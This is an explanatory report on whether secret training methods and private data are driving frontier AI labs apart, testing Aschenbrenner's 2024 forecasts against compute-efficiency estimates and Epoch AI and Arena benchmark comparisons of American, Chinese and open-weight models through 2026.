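# Whether private data and secret training methods drive frontier AI labs apart, and how far security decides it

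## What is the prediction, and where does it come from?

Frontier labs are companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that April, predicted in a long essay that these companies would become less alike. He argued that they had nearly used up the public text on which they trained their models. Each would look for its own solution and keep it secret, and the labs with good solutions would get further ahead of the rest. He also argued that the labs guarded their discoveries so badly that China would soon have them.

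Aschenbrenner previously worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to a course guide from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an investment fund, also named Situational Awareness, that manages more than $1.5 billion. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) draws, as he acknowledged at the start, on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, and "SF-gossip", meaning talk among people who work on AI in San Francisco. Anyone can check the figures on data, but some of his statements about life inside the labs rest on what friends told him.

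### How a lab trains a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the lab runs the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Software first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. At each token, the model predicts the next one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of these corrections, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict text.

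The number of arithmetic operations in this process is the training compute, C. For a model with N weights and a training set of D tokens, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that around 20 tokens per weight gives the best result. Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives C ≈ 0.3 × D², so the text a lab needs grows with the square root of its compute, and a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the amount of text needed more than doubles every year.

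Pretraining leaves a model that continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks, so labs train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Automatic scoring works where answers are easy to check, as with maths problems that have known solutions or software that must pass tests. A set of tasks with automatic scoring is called a reinforcement learning environment. This kind of training needs very little human text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, from which the training process generated trillions of tokens of attempts.

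A lab can keep its data, methods and weights secret from its rivals. Private data include customers' conversations with a model and reinforcement learning environments that the lab has built or bought. A secret method is an unpublished technique or piece of know-how that materially improves a model, such as a better way to filter text or to score a model's attempts at a task. The weights are the finished model, stored as a single large file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Some developers give this file away, as Meta does with its Llama models, and such models are called open-weight. A copy of the weights does not reveal how to build the next model, which is why Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would not have helped China much.

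Better methods increase a lab's effective compute, just as extra chips do. If a new technique reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, the lab that owns it has ten times the effective compute of a lab with the same hardware but without the technique. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner estimated that raw training compute and the efficiency of methods were each growing about threefold a year. On those numbers, methods matter roughly as much as hardware, and a lab that fell behind on them would soon be at a noticeable disadvantage.

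### The data wall

The data wall is the point at which a lab has used nearly all good public text and more compute alone stops helping much. Aschenbrenner argued from a few figures that it was near. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, held over 100 trillion, but much of that was spam and duplication, and simple deduplication left about 30 trillion. He concluded that Llama 3 was already using basically all the data. Llama 3's total was only about half of the 30 trillion, so his conclusion holds only if much of the rest was not worth training on, which is plausible for web text. Code was scarcer still, since public GitHub repositories held only a few trillion tokens. A lab can train on the same text again, but Aschenbrenner cited academic work in which the gain from repetition fell to almost nothing after about 16 passes.

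Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, made a more careful estimate for Epoch AI in the same month. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is ten times the 30 trillion that Aschenbrenner gave for Common Crawl without its duplicates, in part because it allows for several passes over the same text. They gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when models would use the whole stock. They estimated that this was enough text for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations at the most efficient ratio of text to weights (the rough formula above gives 3 × 10²⁸), and they expected runs of that size in 2028. That date still looks about right. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and if runs grow fivefold each year, they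 will be a hundred times larger in just under three years.

The date also depends on how much labs overtrain their models, which means training them on far more than 20 tokens per weight. A company with many users may accept the extra training cost to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would exhaust the stock by 2027, and that a factor of 100 would exhaust it by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 by a factor of 10.

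In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They pushed the date back after other researchers published two findings. The first was that carefully filtered web text could beat books and scientific papers as training material, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. The second was that training on the same text several times did little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five.

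*AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report, again estimates the stock of public text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and projects that frontier training runs will use all of it before 2030 if trends continue. But Epoch AI does not expect this to stop the growth of training. Images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, although nobody knows how much a model gains from them. Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, may matter more. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or some 36 trillion a year, which is more than twice the size of Llama 3's training set. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in continued scaling, commissioned the report, though the views in it are Epoch AI's own.

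Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner agree that public text is running out and that labs will probably get round the shortage. Neither knows how much progress the labs have already made. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, pointed out that outsiders' knowledge of how much a model can learn from limited text comes from research that labs published before they became secretive, and that most of this research assumed unlimited data. After a few years of deliberate work, labs could have found ways to train models that learn more from the same text without outsiders knowing.

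### From a shared recipe to private ones

According to Aschenbrenner, labs published nearly everything until about 2022. The basic recipe was to train ever larger versions of the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, on internet text. Many of the refinements were public too, including the 20-to-1 ratio and "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs for each token. Anyone could follow the recipe, so open-weight models were respectable, and how good a company's model was depended mostly on how much money it had raised and how many chips it had bought.

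The data wall undermines this recipe because labs run out of new data to train on. A lab then has to get more out of each token, and Aschenbrenner thought there was a lot more to get. He compared pretraining to skimming a dense maths textbook. A student who wants to understand the book reads a few pages, discusses them with friends, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. He saw synthetic data and reinforcement learning as attempts to let models study more like this. His precedent was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by imitating expert games, then played millions of games against itself and became good enough to beat the best human players. In mid-2024 no lab had published an equivalent of the self-play stage for language models, so each would have to invent its own.

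They would also do so in secret. The leading labs had stopped publishing their efficiency gains, with good reason. Aschenbrenner valued even a threefold saving in compute at tens of billions of dollars or more, given the cost of the coming data centres. He therefore expected "more variance between the different labs" in the years ahead. One frontier lab could get stuck at the data wall while another found a breakthrough and raced ahead, and open source projects would find it much harder to compete.

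He made this prediction as an aside in a chapter about how fast AI as a whole would advance, and he gave no number. Predicting more variance between labs is also a weaker claim than predicting that the leader will extend its lead, since the current leader may be the lab that gets stuck. He also saw a real chance that nobody would solve the data problem, in which case the gap would presumably shrink as slower labs caught up with the stalled faster ones.

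Aschenbrenner made the stronger version of the prediction in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he forecast far more divergence between labs, between countries, and between proprietary and open models. He expected a few American labs to be way ahead, with a lead equivalent to ten or a hundred times the compute, "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". He did not repeat that condition beside his remark about variance, but it applies there too, because a method gives no lab an advantage if every lab has it.

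### The forecast of leaks

Aschenbrenner did not expect the condition to hold. He wrote that within 12 to 24 months, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). That window ran from June 2025 to June 2026, counting from June 2024. He used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system able to do the full work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner based his case on the many ways secrets could leave the labs without a break-in. Thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, with almost no background checks and few internal barriers. Researchers discussed their work at parties. Anyone who knew the secrets could take a job at a Chinese company, and he had heard from friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior posts.

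He thought weights were badly protected too, but he considered methods the more urgent problem. The labs were working out their answers to the data wall then, while the theft of weights would become grave only once a model could do AI research itself. He did not think leaks were inevitable. Perhaps a few dozen people need to know how to make any one breakthrough work, and a lab could vet and monitor that many. Quantitative trading firms, which bet on markets with secret mathematical strategies, keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Labs have changed their security since 2024, so his description is evidence only about that year.

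### Why the two claims pull against each other

Private methods can drive labs apart only if they stay private for a while. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on competition with China, Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected Western labs to be well ahead by default, with an advantage that might equal a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he also expected China to steal the key methods and match American capabilities unless the labs were locked down very soon.

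The two forecasts are compatible because one applies if the labs keep their secrets and the other applies if they don't. Aschenbrenner made clear that he thought the labs weren't keeping them. Taken at his word, he predicted that the gap between the United States and China would close, though he thought better security could give the United States a large lead.

The conflict is less direct among the American labs. If a Chinese intelligence service steals a method from OpenAI, it passes the method to companies in China, and Anthropic learns nothing. Aschenbrenner joked in a footnote that the labs were sharing their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. If theft by a foreign state were the only leak, American labs could drift apart while China kept up with all of them. But most of the weaknesses he listed can also expose a lab's methods to its American competitors. Gossip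 at a San Francisco party and employees who change jobs reach a competitor across town at least as easily as they reach Beijing. A Chinese company might also publish what it had obtained, making it available to everyone.

The prediction depends heavily on the word "instantly", because a method that leaks after a year still gives its owner a year's lead. A lab that keeps finding new methods before the old ones leak could stay ahead indefinitely despite poor security. Aschenbrenner did not say how quickly a method would have to leak to cancel the advantage.

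This makes the prediction hard to test by comparing models alone. If the leading models are close in capability, secret methods may be worth little, or they may be worth a great deal but leak quickly. A wide gap would also be inconclusive, because the leading lab may just have bought more chips.

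## What has to be true for secrecy to drive labs apart?

A secret method saves its owner compute for as long as rivals have to do without it. Secrecy can drive labs apart only if several other things are also true. Aschenbrenner did not list them, but his prediction depends on these five:

- The private advantage is large. A lab that knows the secret has to get much more out of the same chips than a lab that doesn't. If labs with equal training compute produced equally capable models, this would be false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports wide differences in how efficiently companies turn compute into benchmark scores, which counts in its favour.
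- Rivals cannot buy the advantage or rediscover it. This fails if data suppliers sell the same material to every lab, or if researchers elsewhere have the same idea within a few months.
- The secret does not leak, whether through theft, gossip or staff who change jobs. A leak does damage only if the rival can use what it gets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that a stolen training recipe has value only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. Other frontier labs have all of these.
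- Rivals cannot make up for worse methods with more chips. A follower that spent its way level with the leader would show this to be false.
- Something keeps widening the lead. A lead can last for years without growing. To grow, it needs a further cause: rivals might wait longer and longer for each method, or never get some of them at all. The lead might also feed on itself, if a better model brings in revenue that pays for more chips and researchers, or speeds up the lab's own research. If the leader's margin stays the same from year to year, or if labs keep overtaking one another, nothing of the kind is happening.

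### What a delay is worth

Suppose that the leading lab's methods improve threefold a year, so that each year it needs a third as much compute to train a model of a given standard. A second lab invents nothing and gets each of the leader's methods L months late. It is therefore always using the methods that the leader had L months earlier. If the two labs have the same chips, the leader's advantage in effective compute is

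3^(L/12)

A delay of 4 months gives the leader 1.4 times the follower's effective compute, 12 months gives it 3 times, and 24 months gives it 9 times. The leader has to keep each method secret for about 25 months to get a tenfold lead, and about 50 months to get a hundredfold lead.

These numbers give a rough sense of how fast a leak would have to be to count as Aschenbrenner's "instantly". If methods leak after four months, a rival can cancel the advantage with 44% more chips, which a well-funded lab can probably afford. If they leak after two years, it needs nine times as many chips. Even if rivals learn everything on the day a model comes out, the leader keeps some advantage while they train their own. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), assumes this training takes three months, which would leave the leader with 1.3 times its rivals' effective compute.

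Compute can also add to the leader's advantage. According to the same essay, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If methods improve threefold a year, a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute would need methods about two years ahead to match it. Ho thinks that the labs with the most compute are also more likely to find the best methods, since they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A lab with ten times a rival's chips and methods a year ahead has thirty times the effective compute.

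### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate is only one estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take it from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of getting a given benchmark score from a frontier model has fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and companies cut their margins. When it compares only open models, to control for competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices, better methods account for about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

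Some newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and used it to estimate a sixfold yearly gain, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Ho reviewed the evidence and settled on a guess of about tenfold a year for all training, including what labs do after pretraining, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a still higher estimate. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. That minimum falls quickly partly because later developers can train on a stronger model's answers.

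The yearly rate makes a large difference to how much secrecy a lead requires:

| Yearly gain from methods | Lead after a 4-month delay | After 12 months | After 24 months | Delay for a tenfold lead | Delay for a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 2× | 4× | 40 months | 80 months |
| 3× | 1.4× | 3× | 9× | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6× | 1.8× | 6× | 36× | 15 months | 31 months |
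| 10× | 2.2× | 10× | 100× | 12 months | 24 months |

The estimates vary so much because outsiders rarely know how much compute a lab used, and because benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow them for long. Researchers often have to fit a line through a handful of models. In an extreme case Ho gives, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A simpler explanation than rapid progress is that OpenAI had better methods than xAI in both months. Treating the difference as one month's progress would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

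The same problem affects the more careful estimates. The 2024 study, led by Ho, assumed that all labs had equally good methods and data at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate much faster or as much as nine times slower. The standard estimate of how much a delay is worth therefore assumes that no lab has a private advantage. Threefold is still a reasonable working figure, since several different approaches give similar results, but a true rate of twofold or tenfold would not be surprising.

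### Ten to a hundred times

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* assumes that methods improve about 3.2 times a year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, two years of secrecy produce a tenfold lead and four years produce a hundredfold lead. He expected American labs to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default, so his figure of a 10 to 100 times lead roughly follows from his assumptions.

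He also counted improvements that labs make after pretraining, which he called "unhobbling". Examples include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *From GPT-4 to AGI* cites an Epoch AI survey in which such techniques typically improved results on many benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would. A lab that kept secret a technique equivalent to ten times more compute would immediately have a tenfold lead, without having to accumulate secrets for two years.

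This makes his range easier to reach than the threefold formula implies. But the gains depend heavily on the task, and a technique that gives a tenfold gain on maths problems may do little for a model's general knowledge. Labs also published both techniques, so neither kept anyone ahead for long. If Ho's tenfold yearly rate is right and is meant to include such gains, one year of secrecy is enough for a tenfold lead and two years for a hundredfold lead.

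Measured lags are shorter than that. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If that lag came entirely from methods, it would be equivalent to a 1.9-fold difference in compute if methods become three times as efficient each year, and a 3.8-fold difference if they become ten times as efficient.

The lag probably doesn't all come from methods, because a lab can also fall behind because it has fewer chips. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so with threefold yearly progress in methods, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, or 4.9-fold in seven months. A lab with the same methods as the leader but a fifth of the chips would therefore also be about seven months behind.

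### Why a lead need not grow

If the delay stays the same, the leader never gets further ahead. If effective compute triples each year and the follower is 12 months behind, the leader always has three times as much. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year in a fairly straight line, so a lab that stays a year behind stays about 0.55 units behind. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It matters to customers, but the gap is constant, whereas Aschenbrenner predicted that labs would diverge.

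The gap grows if the delay gets longer, which might happen if labs stopped publishing altogether and got better at guarding what they know. If progress is threefold a year, each extra month of delay increases the lead by about 10%, and lengthening the delay from 6 months to 12 increases it from 1.7 times to 3 times.

The leader's advantage also grows if some methods never reach the follower. If a fifth of each year's progress stays private for good, the advantage increases by about 25% a year and passes tenfold after ten and a half years. If half stays private, it passes tenfold in a little over four years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe why some methods might stay private this long. A rival can see that a model reasons before it answers and set out to build the same thing, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the model's behaviour. But even a perfectly guarded method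 loses its value once something better replaces it, so the leader would need a steady supply of new secret methods.

Faster progress widens the gap even when both labs speed up together, because the leader gains more during the same delay. If methods improve twice as fast, each year brings two threefold improvements, or a ninefold gain. A 12-month delay is then worth nine times the compute instead of three. A 7-month delay is worth 3.6 times instead of 1.9, and if overall capability also advances twice as fast, the gap on the scale of Ho and colleagues grows from 0.32 units to 0.64.

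This widening happens only once, while the leader is already working at the new speed and the follower is still receiving methods from the slower period. Afterwards the ratio is constant again at its higher level. The gap keeps growing this way only if the pace keeps rising, which might happen if the labs' own models do more and more of the research. For the same reason, followers can match the leader sooner without narrowing the gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models took about half as long to match the frontier in each successive era. If progress was also twice as fast each time, the gap in effective compute did not shrink.

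So far the model has assumed that the follower discovers nothing, but most of these labs make discoveries of their own. Suppose instead that the leader produces 60% of the progress and its rival 40%, that their discoveries don't overlap, and that each lab gets the other's a year late. The leader's advantage is then 3^0.2, or about 1.25 times, compared with 3 times in the original model. If the two labs produce equal shares, there is no gap between them, although both have worse models than they would if they shared everything. Secrecy therefore mostly slows well-matched labs down, and it drives labs apart only if one is consistently better at making discoveries or at keeping them secret.

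The gap between labs can also widen without secrets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A published method of this kind helps the lab with the most compute more than it helps the others.

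The same work attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between the amount of training text and the number of weights. The 72% is extrapolated from tiny training runs to the size of 2023's models, so the exact share is doubtful. If it is roughly right, progress depends more on a few large discoveries than on a steady flow of small ones. A lab that kept one of these large discoveries secret would get far ahead, then lose most of its lead when the secret got out.

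### The theory that followers catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that diminishing returns will close the gap even if the leader keeps spending more. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it cannot fall below a certain floor because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each increase brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

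They compare a leader that increases its spending on compute about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and from better methods (2.8-fold). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of a = 3.9 a year and the leader's by b = 14. If both start with compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

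A(aᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(bᵗC₀)^(−α)

where A is a constant and α, about 0.155, sets how quickly returns diminish. Both terms shrink towards zero. The leader's shrinks faster, so a gap opens, and then it closes as the follower's term shrinks too. With their figures the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and has fallen to 0.09 by the tenth year, although the leader is by then using over 300,000 times as much compute. The timing depends on α. With the lower value that researchers accepted before 2022, the peak comes after about ten years.

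Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that when everyone gets a better method, large developers stay ahead unless performance has a ceiling. The method lets small developers do what only large ones could do before, but it also lets large developers do something new. Pilz and colleagues add that private methods would widen the gap, and that in direct competition, such as trading, even a small advantage may bring most of the reward.

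*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026), from Gundlach and Thompson's group at MIT, works out when the catch-up theory holds. It proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizon grows faster than this limit allows, so the leader stays ahead on that measure.

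In their worked example, a developer with a fixed budget follows the leader's path at 0.55 of the leader's speed, so it falls more than five months further behind every year, without end. On four-minute tasks the difference still disappears, because both developers' models eventually succeed almost every time. "Catching up" here means that a particular test no longer shows the remaining difference. That is enough for some purposes, such as playing chess, where any phone can now beat the world champion and few people need a stronger opponent.

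The choice of measure matters just as much for a lead that comes from secrets. If a follower is always one year behind, its score on a fixed benchmark converges with the leader's as both approach 100%, but on the scale of Ho and colleagues it stays 0.55 units behind. They also estimate that a gain of that size multiplies the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can handle, by 7.6. If the follower's model can handle one-hour tasks, the leader's can handle 7.6-hour tasks. A year later the figures are 7.6 and 58 hours, so the difference has grown from 6.6 hours to about 50. The same one-year delay can therefore look like convergence, stability or divergence, so a fair test of Aschenbrenner's prediction has to track the delay itself, or the ratio of effective compute, as well as the scores.

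Secrecy weakens the catch-up theory because the follower's progress comes largely from methods that the theory assumes everyone shares. Fogelson and colleagues call this assumption a simplification and accept that frontier companies may stop some methods and data from spreading, which could slow their followers substantially. With their growth rates, if only half of the progress in methods reached the follower, it would move at 0.34 of the leader's speed instead of 0.55 and fall behind by about eight months a year instead of five. They maintain that the gap on limited measures would still close in the long run as long as some progress is shared. This is mathematically correct, and in their formula cheaper chips alone would eventually close the gap. But they also say that the gap may widen first and take a long time to close. Aschenbrenner's prediction about the next few years is therefore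 consistent with the theory.

The theory may also not cover reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the techniques that Aschenbrenner expected labs to use to get past the data wall and to keep secret. Gundlach and colleagues derived it for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, where perfect prediction sets the limit. They say they are uncertain about these techniques, which change what a model learns as well as how well it learns it.

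## Have the leading labs' public models moved apart?

The gaps between public models have widened and narrowed since Aschenbrenner made his prediction in June 2024. Chinese labs, developers of open-weight models and several American labs have fallen further behind the leader and then caught up again. The strongest sign of divergence came in the first half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic moved about five months ahead of Google, xAI and Meta.

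Because any one benchmark soon becomes too easy, Epoch AI combines the results of many in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

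so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half marks. Software then finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with a rough doubling of a model's time horizon.

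### The leading American labs

The table gives each lab's best public score at half-yearly intervals and in mid-August 2026, with the best Chinese model for comparison. The scores are Epoch AI's as of 1 September 2026.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 128.8 | 130.0 | 127.2 | – | 122.6 | 125.3 |
| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 130.8 | 129.0 | 133.1 |
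| Mid-2025 | 147.5 | 143.0 | 145.8 | 141.0 | 133.0 | 142.0 |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 146.9 | 133.0 | 146.5 |
| Mid-2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 154.6 | 152.1 | 152.6 | 153.6 |
| 13 August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 156.2 | 155.2 | 157.3 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 2.8 points of each other in mid-2024. The spread jumped to 8.4 points at the end of the year, after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. All of OpenAI's main rivals had their own reasoning models within a few months, and the spread has since moved between 4.5 and 7.9 points with no clear trend.

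The gap looks even steadier when measured in months of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advanced by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has advanced by about 14 a year since. The 2.8-point spread in mid-2024 therefore equaled nearly six months of progress at the earlier rate, and the 5.4-point gap between Anthropic and Google in August 2026 equaled between four and five months at the later rate.

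OpenAI led for most of this period. From September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models, to June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI held the top score on 596 of 635 days and Google held it on the other 39. But each of OpenAI's leading models in that time led only briefly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead by a single model, o1's, lasted just over three months. The margins were often too small to mean much. The 90% intervals for recent scores extend about 2 or 3 points either side, so Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over OpenAI's best model could easily be noise.

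By August 2026 there was a clearer split, with OpenAI and Anthropic close together and everyone else some way behind. A model's lag can be measured as the time between its release and that of the first model to score at least as well. By this measure, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 5.3 months behind, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 5.9, and xAI's Grok 4.6 was 6.2. xAI had lost ground, since Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.20 in February 2026 had each been about three months behind. Google's position is less clear because Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models, and it had not released a larger Pro model since February. The two leaders improved again in September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164.

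Meta's record shows why a gap at any one date is weak evidence that the labs are moving apart. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, scored 133, which put them nearly seven months behind the frontier, and Meta released nothing better for a year. At the end of 2025 it was 22 points behind OpenAI, by far the widest gap in the table. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored almost 20 points higher than Llama 4, and by August Meta was 7 points behind the leader, so any secret methods that kept it from the frontier in 2025 didn't do so for long.

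People who compare the models by using them see much smaller differences. On the Arena Leaderboard, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds four companies within 25 rating points of one another in March 2026: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. In the previous year's edition, the top four spanned about 97 points. The ratings work like those in chess, where a lead of d points gives an expected share of wins of

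1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 22-point lead, Anthropic's model would be chosen over OpenAI's in about 53% of votes between the two. With a 97-point lead, it would be chosen in 64%.

OpenAI came last of the four on Arena in the same month that it led the ECI by more than 3 points. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and most everyday questions are probably too easy to separate the best models. The ECI, by contrast, includes competition mathematics, research-level science and long programming tasks, which few voters could grade. The convergence on Arena may mean that the four labs' models have become about equally good to chat with but still differ on harder work.

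### American and Chinese labs

Chinese labs have trailed American labs but have not fallen far behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that the Chinese lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged seven. The longest lags came early. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored slightly below GPT-4, then almost 14 months old. On the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven and a half months behind in December 2025, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 4.4 months behind in July 2026.

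The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one has risen and fallen. It was 4.7 points in mid-2024, 9.6 at the end of that year, 5.5 in mid-2025, close to 9 for the next two half-years, and 5.2 in August 2026. The first and last gaps are about the same size in points, but the last is shorter in time. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, the best Chinese model in mid-2024, was more than a year behind when it came out, while Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind. The frontier now moves more than twice as fast as it did, so the same number of points means a shorter lag.

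Kimi K3 also scored slightly higher than the best public models from Google, xAI and Meta, though the differences are well within the margin of error. In August 2026, then, two American companies were ahead of the best Chinese lab, and the other three were level with it. That makes it hard to treat American labs as a single group pulling away from China.

Stanford HAI goes further and says that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its figures from Arena fit this only loosely. DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the top American model in February 2025, but the gap had grown to 39 points by March 2026. That is still small, since voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford HAI expresses the 39 points as 2.7%, which has no real meaning because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the percentage by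 two fifths without changing the gap between the models.

Since early 2025, Chinese models have mostly trailed American models by four to eight months. Neither of Aschenbrenner's scenarios for China, a long American lead or a draw, describes these results well.

### Closed and open-weight models

The best open-weight model was Chinese at every date in the table, and at all but one it was also the best Chinese model overall. The gap between closed and open models is therefore largely the same as the gap between US and Chinese models.

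Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent estimates. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts old and new models on one scale. For each major open model, he counted the days from when a public closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, 175 days.

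These five releases are prominent, so they show how open developers do at their best. Their lag behind the frontier shows no upward trend, and each successive Chinese model of the three was closer to the frontier. Amazon has far more money than Moonshot, but the best American open model was almost four months further behind at release than the best Chinese one.

The average gap for all the leading open models is similar. Epoch AI put it at three months and about 7 ECI points in October 2025. Epoch AI then found an average of four months and 8 points for January to May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The gap had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

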